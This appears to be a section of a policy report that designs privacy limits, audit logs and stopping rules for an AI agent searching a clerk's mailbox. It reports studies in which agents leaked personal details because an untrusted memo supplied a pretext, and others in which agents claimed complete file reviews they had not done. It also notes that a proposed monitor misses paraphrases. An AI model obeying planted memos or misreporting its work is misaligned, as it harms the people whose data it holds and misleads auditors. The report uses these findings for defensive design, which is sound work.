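Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, an August study, tested whether agents obey a use limit when someone gives them a plausible reason to break it. Each of five DeepSeek and Claude models had access to an invented person's age, gender, income and occupation, and had to prepare a product offer. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that the offer required these details. The instructions varied in how firmly they restricted the use of the details:

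| Instruction to the model | Sessions with a leak |
| --- | --- |
| No restriction | 20 of 30 |
| Keep personal data to a minimum | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 14 of 30 |
| The same ban, which also overrides any memo | 8 of 30 |

The models leaked at least one detail in 60 of 120 sessions, and in 40 of the 90 with a stated restriction. When they leaked, they copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. Under the strictest instruction, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. The test used a single invented task, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work. But a dishonest supplier could try the same trick by writing on an invoice that a refund requires the reason for any staff absence.

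Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model might use a forbidden detail without copying it. They set the person's income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000 and told two DeepSeek models not to use it. The models chose the standard product in all 60 calls. When allowed to match the product to the income, they did so correctly in all 30 calls. The wording of the offers varied a lot, but it varied just as much when the income stayed the same.

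The finding is narrow, but a company could use the same method. It could change the diagnosis in a test copy of the clerk's email, run the search several times with each version, and compare the conclusions.

A proposed monitor blocks a tool call if protected data would go to the wrong place or serve the wrong purpose. In a small test, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It recognises exact copies and conversions that somebody has registered beforehand, but misses paraphrases. For example, it could catch the name of the clerk's illness but let through a remark about hospital visits.

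### What a use limit cannot undo

The GDPR applies as soon as the reader opens the first message, even if a limit restricts how the contents are used. The limit can count as a safeguard in the compatibility test, but the company must still comply with data minimisation.

A model also cannot unread what is in its context, so telling it to ignore the diagnosis is not enough. A separate reader largely solves this problem, because software deletes the reader's context after each message. The deletion has to include logs and any copies the model's supplier holds. The supplier should also commit not to train on the messages, as several companies have promised the Irish regulator.

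A separate reader moves access from one program to another rather than removing it, just as officials still saw private papers in the European Commission's virtual data room. But the reader can do much less with what it reads, because it cannot combine messages or choose what to send to the manager.

Its mistakes are harder to find, though. If the reader answers "no" for the one email that explains the payment, the agent never sees it. A reviewer can discover the mistake only by opening messages the system is supposed to keep private.

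### Does it matter if only a machine reads?

Suppose the reader opens 599 irrelevant messages, answers "no" each time and keeps nothing. No person learns anything, so it is not obvious what harm anyone has suffered. Some critics of broad surveillance fear that it will harm innocent people by mistake, lead to heavier enforcement of minor laws, or give officials an excuse to go further. In a *Boston Review* essay, Simon replies that people could make slippery slope arguments against almost any kind of law enforcement. These fears all concern what happens after the reading, so a strict use limit could in principle address them.

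Others object to the collection itself. Brookman and Hans (2013) argue in *Why Collection Matters* that consumers have a legitimate interest in whether companies collect their data at all. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) reports a lecture in which Nissenbaum described unrestricted collection as a form of domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as one person's ability to interfere in another's affairs. An employer whose software can read every mailbox has this ability even if the employer never misuses it. The employer could change the reader's questions next month without the clerk noticing.

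Relying on use limits alone also faces a practical objection. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, cited in O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices*, expects businesses to collect everything if they face no limits on collection and can decide for themselves which uses are harmful. Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, finds it suspicious that the case for regulating only use fits the business model of dominant companies so well.

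What the software looks for also matters. In the baseball case, Kozinski discussed tools that can identify known illegal files without opening them, and wanted investigators to get specific permission before using them. Software that checks whether messages explain a payment is less threatening to the clerk than software that checks for signs of dishonesty, even though both read the same words.

Machine reading therefore probably does less harm than human reading, but it is not harmless. The worked example gave the mailbox a privacy cost of 15. If a separate reader reduced this to 5, the average cost of the full search would fall from 8.3 to 5.3, and the agent should still search the mailbox last. If the company instead gave machine reading a privacy cost of zero, the agent should open the mailbox first in every inquiry, rather than only in the 30% of cases where the log and the folder don't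 provide the answer.

### When a use limit is enough

A use limit should usually supplement a reading limit. The company should first filter messages by date, sender and search term, which reduces how much the agent reads and has few drawbacks. A use limit can then protect irrelevant details in the messages the agent still reads.

Within those outer limits, it could stand in for a decision about each message if the company meets four conditions:

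- Nobody can narrow the search further without reading the messages.
- Software enforces the fixed format, so that the limit does not depend on an instruction to a model.
- Someone outside the investigation approves the reader's questions and can check that the company has deleted the text.
- Employees know beforehand that such searches can happen.

A search of the 35 messages that mention the supplier could meet these conditions. If none of them contains the explanation, the reader could read the other 565 with little risk that the manager would learn about anyone's private life. But the company would be reading many people's messages only because it had run out of clues. A use limit makes such a search less harmful, but it does not give the company a reason to do it.

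## What would a specification for one search task look like?

A workable specification sets the question, the limits of the search, the reading order and the conditions for opening the clerk's mailbox, but it does not list in advance which messages the agent will read. The specification below, for the double-payment search, is this report's own. No company has tested it, and figures such as the ten-message limit are made up.

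### The specification

1. The agent must find out why the company paid this supplier twice in March. It does not pursue any other question, such as how well the clerk works.
2. An answer names the event that led to the second payment and cites a record that shows it. An explanation that merely fits the records does not count.
3. The agent may use the payment log, the finance team's shared folder and the clerk's mailbox, and only items dated from February to April. In the mailbox, it may use only messages between the clerk and the supplier, or between the clerk and a colleague whose initials are beside one of the two payments.
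4. The agent reads the log first, then the folder, then the mailbox. It may skip a source if something it has read shows that the explanation cannot be there. Before opening each source, it records what it expects to find and how likely that is.
5. Before the agent requests the mailbox, the manager asks the supplier for a statement of account. Unless somebody suspects fraud, she also asks the clerk what happened.
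6. A request for the mailbox cites a record that the agent has already read and that points to the clerk's correspondence. Having found nothing elsewhere is not enough.
7. The clerk's representative, not the manager, approves or refuses the request. No reply counts as a refusal.
8. Mail software finds the messages within clause 3 that contain either invoice number, and lists their senders, recipients, dates and subject lines. The agent proposes up to ten to open, and the representative approves the selection.
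9. A separate model with no tools, the reader, opens each approved message. It returns only whether the message helps to explain the payment, any matching invoice numbers, and a cause from a fixed list.
10. If a message contains health data, as the email about sick leave does, the reader still returns only these facts. It also marks the message as sensitive, and only the representative can see the mark. The answer may say that a colleague took over the invoices, but not why.
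11. Software suspends the agent's access when the agent submits an answer, and ends it when the manager confirms that the answer meets clause 2. It also ends access when the agent has used up the permitted sources, when the representative refuses the last of them, or after 40 tool calls. "Not found" is an acceptable result.
12. The manager receives the answer and a reference to the supporting record, but no message text. If the agent found nothing, she receives a list of the places it searched. If the search reached the mailbox, the clerk receives a list of the messages that the software listed and the reader opened, with the reasons, even if the reader opened none.
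13. Software outside the agent logs every step, including refused requests, without copying message text. The company deletes both models' contexts and any notes within a week, and the log after a year.
14. A new question, source, person or period needs a new specification. If the agent comes across something else, such as a gift from another supplier, it does not follow it up.

### Where the clauses come from

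In the table, "yes" means a framework leads to the clause, and "partly" means it supports the clause but leaves something important open.

| Clause | Contextual integrity | Purpose limitation | Minimisation case law | Other source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Question | No | Yes | No | |
| 2. What counts as an answer | No | No | No | The company's choice |
| 3. Outer bound | Partly | Partly | Yes | |
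| 4. Reading order | No | No | Partly | Search theory |
| 5. Asking people first | No | No | Yes | |
| 6. Evidence for the mailbox | Partly | Partly | Partly | Competition cases |
| 7. Who approves | No | No | No | Intelligence agencies |
| 8. Subject lines first | No | No | Partly | Intelligence agencies, Finnish law |
| 9. Separate reader | No | Partly | Partly | Filter teams |
| 10. Sick-leave email | Yes | Partly | Partly | |
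| 11. Stopping | No | Partly | Partly | The company's choice if the agent finds nothing |
| 12. Reports | Partly | No | No | Finnish law |
| 13. Log and deletion | No | No | Partly | Storage limitation |
| 14. Changes | No | Yes | No | |

None of the three frameworks supplies clause 2, clause 7, or the part of clause 11 that ends an unsuccessful search. All three support asking for a reason in clause 6, but none determines how good the reason must be.

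Clause 6 is stricter than the worked example, in which the agent opens the mailbox whenever the log and the folder have failed. If only half of the explanations in the mailbox leave a clue in the log or the folder, the agent under clause 6 finds the answer 85% of the time, at an average privacy cost of 6.05. The expected gain is 0.85 × 40 − 6.05 = 27.95, against 31.7 for always going on to the mailbox, so the clause is a mistake by the company's own figures.

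That changes if the explanation may be in none of the three sources. The lack of a clue is then evidence that the explanation isn't in the mailbox, and the clause is right once the chance that no source holds it exceeds one in five, down from one in three when the missing clue isn't counted. The company could also keep the clause because the manager chose the figures and the clerk bears most of the burden.

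### Finnish law on an absent employee's email

Finland's *Act on the Protection of Privacy in Working Life* (2004, available in English from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment) has rules similar to the subject-line check in clause 8 and the report to the clerk in clause 12. An employer may check the sender, recipient and title of an absent employee's messages to see whether any belong to the employer. It may do so only if the employee works independently and no system records the work, such messages evidently exist, the employer cannot get the employee's consent in reasonable time, and the matter cannot wait.

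The employer may then open a message only if those details show that it clearly belongs to the employer and is essential to its operations, and if nobody can reach the sender and recipient. A system administrator helps open it, and another person must be present. Those involved sign a report for the employee on what they opened and why, and they must report even if they opened nothing. Employers must also store health data separately and erase it as soon as the grounds for processing it end.

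Karelia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, puts these rules into forms in its procedure *Retrieving and Opening an Employee's Email* (2013). One form has a box to tick when the search finds no message that needs opening, and staff attach a list of the messages they left unopened. The procedure treats listing subject lines as a single event with a beginning and an end, which suits an agent better than permanent access to an index.

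The finance manager's company probably could not use the specification unchanged in Finland, partly because its payment log and shared folder record much of the clerk's work. The February to April window may also be too long, since Karelia requires consent to list subject lines from earlier than the period just before the absence. The Finnish Act refers only to sender, recipient and title, so it would not cover searching the text of messages for an invoice number. The sick-leave email, with the subject "next week", does not clearly belong to the employer, so the company could not open it even if it contained the explanation.

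### Two runs of the search

In one run, the agent expects a duplicate entry and estimates a 30% chance that the log holds the explanation. It finds the same invoice number on 5 March and 19 March and submits this as the answer. The manager confirms it, and software then ends the agent's access. An auditor sees one source, a reason recorded beforehand, two entries that support the answer, and no request for anyone's mail.

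In the other run, the clerk is away and the explanation is in the mailbox. The auditor sees the following:

| Step | Reason recorded beforehand | Decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open payment log | Possible duplicate entry | Software allows it | Two invoice numbers, same amount, a colleague's initials beside the second payment |
| Open shared folder | Compare the two invoices | Software allows it | The second invoice replaces the first "as agreed by email" |
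| Ask supplier and clerk | Clause 5 | Manager does it | The supplier confirms both payments, and the clerk is away |
| List messages with either invoice number | The note on the second invoice | Representative approves | Three messages with the supplier, one to the colleague with the subject "next week" |
| Open the three supplier messages | They may record the agreement | Representative approves | "Corrected invoice" |
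| Open the message to the colleague | The initials in the log | Representative approves | "Handover between colleagues", second invoice number |
| Submit answer | Clause 2 | Manager confirms | Access ends |

The manager learns that the supplier replaced an invoice the clerk had already paid, and that a colleague who took over the clerk's invoices paid the replacement. She does not learn about the illness. The auditor can check, without opening the email, that each approval came before the reading it covered and that the reader returned only permitted facts.

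The log cannot show whether the representative was right to approve the message called "next week". The representative knew the sender, the recipient and that the message contained the invoice number, but not that it also contained a diagnosis.

### Measuring over-reading

An auditor who reviews many searches needs a figure to compare them. Over-reading can be defined as:

```
over-reading = privacy cost incurred / lowest privacy cost that would have sufficed in hindsight
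```

The worked example gives 8.3 / 6.4, or about 1.3, for reading the sources in order. Reading all three every time gives 20 / 6.4, or about 3.1.

*DetourBench* (2026), a test of agents that explore interactive environments, uses a similar measure. It compares the number of steps an agent takes with the fewest that a searcher who knew the whole environment would need. According to the paper, extra steps do not show that any particular access was unreasonable. Separating bad choices from unavoidable ones would require a reference procedure with only the information the agent had, and the published test does not include one.

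The double-payment example has one, because 8.3 is the lowest average possible for an agent that learns only whether each source it opens holds the explanation. The figure of 3.1 is therefore the product of 20 / 8.3 (about 2.4) and 8.3 / 6.4 (about 1.3). The agent could have avoided the factor of 2.4 by reading in order, but the factor of 1.3 comes from not knowing where the explanation was.

The estimates behind the order may be wrong. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 for the log, 0.2 for the folder and 0.7 for the mailbox, instead of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

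| Procedure | Cost and over-reading, estimates right | Cost and over-reading, estimates wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log, folder, mailbox | 8.3 (1.3) | 15.1 (1.3) |
| Folder, mailbox, log | 13.3 (2.1) | 16.1 (1.4) |
| All three regardless | 20 (3.1) | 20 (1.8) |
| Log and folder only | 3.8 (0.6) | 4.6 (0.4) |

The hindsight minimum rises to 11.4, and the original order is still the best by a small margin. Opening the mailbox before the folder would result in a privacy loss of 15.3, and would be the better choice if the probabilities were 0.1, 0.18 and 0.72. The over-reading ratio hardly changes, but the privacy loss nearly doubles because the agent now opens the mailbox in 70% of searches. The ratio measures how well the agent searched, so the company must also look at the total to see how much privacy people lost.

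The last row shows why nobody should use the ratio alone. An agent that never opens the mailbox scores better than perfect hindsight, because it fails in 30% of searches, or 70% if the estimates are wrong. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of agent privacy, found that the model whose context received the fewest sensitive items did not leak the least, and notes that reading little can mean exploring poorly. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted needless reading among completed tasks only. This raised the rate for all ten agents, including GPT-4.1, which went from 27.8% to 30.8%.

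A small minimum also inflates the ratio. An agent that needed only the log but also opened the folder scores 5 / 1 = 5 for an excess of 4. One that needed only the mailbox but opened all three scores 20 / 15, about 1.3, for an excess of 5. In *OverAct*, Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with a ratio of tools used to tools needed, and reported the absolute excess beside it. They also point out that the ratio can look perfect when an agent replaces a necessary tool with an unnecessary one.

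The auditor should calculate the over-reading figure from totals across many searches, since a single search may score badly through bad luck. As a rough comparison, *Sophrosyne* (2026) found that agents exploring databases inspected table structures up to 65% more often than the correct query required, which would be an over-reading figure of up to 1.65 if every inspection counted equally. Asking the models to reason harder made almost no difference.

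### Making the agent stop

Clause 11 relies on software because agents often continue a search they judge hopeless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. The models whose judgements they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 questions right, but when left alone it answered only one of them.

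Writing the stopping rule into the instructions helped only partly. Telling smaller models how many actions they had left made them wait until the limit to stop, and raising the limit from eight actions to 16 roughly doubled their tool calls without improving their success. When software forced a final answer after five useless results in a row, every model succeeded more often with a failing tool. These agents could sometimes answer from memory, which the manager's agent cannot do, so she will usually get "not found" from a forced stop.

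Agents also stop too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass. Rewording its instructions did not fix this, but it searched further when an outside program could reject its decision to stop. Under clause 2, a corrected invoice alone would not be a complete answer, because it would not explain why somebody paid it.

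How long to search before asking a person is a separate decision, which *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats mathematically. While an agent waits for a reply, it should keep searching only if the burden of the search is less than its chance of success multiplied by the burden that success would avoid, which is that of the answer and the remaining wait. Suppose the clerk's answer counts as 1 unit of burden, each day of waiting as 2, and opening the folder as 4. Once the log has failed to provide the explanation, the folder has a 4/7 chance of holding it. If the clerk will reply in two days, opening the folder avoids 4/7 × 5, or about 2.9 units on average, so the agent should wait. If the clerk is away for a week, opening it avoids 4/7 × 15, or about 8.6 units, so the agent should read the folder.

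A hard limit on steps is a useful backstop. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends one, along with "circuit breakers" that automatically halt an agent when it enters a loop or starts to access data in bulk. The paper also recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent uses a system outside its normal scope.

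### What the log must contain

The auditor cannot rely on the agent's own account of what it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files that fitted easily into their contexts. The agent did not open every file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its final response claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A file counted as opened if at least one line found only in that file entered the agent's context through a tool. By that standard, a search result that displays one such line of an email counts as reading the email, so the mail software in clause 8 must not show previews.

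Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things an auditor must be able to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that if the log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, compliance with clause 7 can't be checked if the log omits the time of the representative's approval. The log also needs to include refused requests, because without them an agent that rewrote its reason three times would look like one that had a good reason from the start.

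*From Rights to Runtime* (Navaie) proposes recording the tool, the data fields exchanged, the purpose, the legal basis, the decision and the outcome for each step. For this search, the company should add the reason and probability from clause 4. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links each claim in an agent's report to the actions and files that support it. In the mailbox run, the claim that a colleague paid the replacement invoice would link to the initials in the log and the fourth message.

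The company that ran the search also keeps the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against tampering: none, a log that only accepts additions, entries linked so that changing one invalidates those after it, and digitally signed entries. Signatures let an outsider check the log without trusting the company's system, so they suit the clerk best. In a test, checking each action and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

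A detailed log is itself a privacy risk. Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target because it may contain the personal data the agent retrieved. AEPD suggests that components such as the language model store no content, and that the company keep what it needs in a separate log for each processing activity. Even the mark on a sensitive message reveals something about the clerk, so clause 10 hides that mark from the manager.

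Common standards are being developed. ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements for logging events in AI systems, and the German standards body DIN lists the European version as a final draft on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that a related European standard had reached public consultation. Both standards support Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. An inquiry into one payment is probably not high-risk, but the company still has to show that it complied with the GDPR. Practitioners have begun to treat records of individual runs as evidence of compliance, as in IAPP's *Who Decides What Data an AI Agent Needs?* (2026), a session at a privacy congress in November.

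### Where the specification breaks

The explanation may be in an unlisted source, such as the bank's website or a chat between the clerk and the colleague. The agent then reports "not found" and names the chat if a record mentioned it, and the manager has to ask for a new specification. This protects people in the chat but slows the search. The auditor also cannot calculate over-reading, because nobody has assigned the chat a privacy cost.

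A question that changes midway causes more trouble. Suppose the manager reads the answer and asks whether the colleague has paid other invoices twice. Clause 14 requires a new specification, and the agent should start with an empty context so that it does not reuse what it learned from the clerk's mail. But a manager could still cover most of the mailbox by asking twenty narrow questions in a row, each with a sound specification. Surapani and colleagues point out that existing permission systems do not limit the combined effect of such requests. The clerk's representative should therefore see how much the company has already read about the clerk before approving another request.

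The rules can also disappear during a long search, because agent software often summarises a full context and the summary may omit a restriction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking for such losses whenever the software summarises or restores a context, but nobody has yet measured how well a model does this on real failures. The company should therefore keep the specification outside the agent's context, in the software that allows or blocks each tool call.

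The specification fails completely for a task such as "look for anything unusual". Clause 2 has nothing to define, so clause 11 can stop the agent only when it runs out of sources or tool calls. Finding one oddity does not end the search, because there may be others, and the agent can rule them out only by reading everything. Any message could be relevant, so the hindsight minimum is the whole collection. A limit of 40 tool calls would end the search, but the number would be arbitrary.

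The manager can replace such a task with questions that have definite answers, such as whether any invoice number appears twice this year, whether the company paid a supplier within a month of a change in its bank details, and whether anyone approved a payment they had entered themselves. The agent can answer these from payment and supplier records without opening anyone's mail.

She could also have the agent check a random sample of payments. If 5% of all payments were irregular, a sample of 60 would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of missing them all. The agent therefore stops after 60 payments, and a clean result is fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% are irregular. Sampling is much less useful for finding a single fraudulent payment, and it doesn't justify opening a mailbox.
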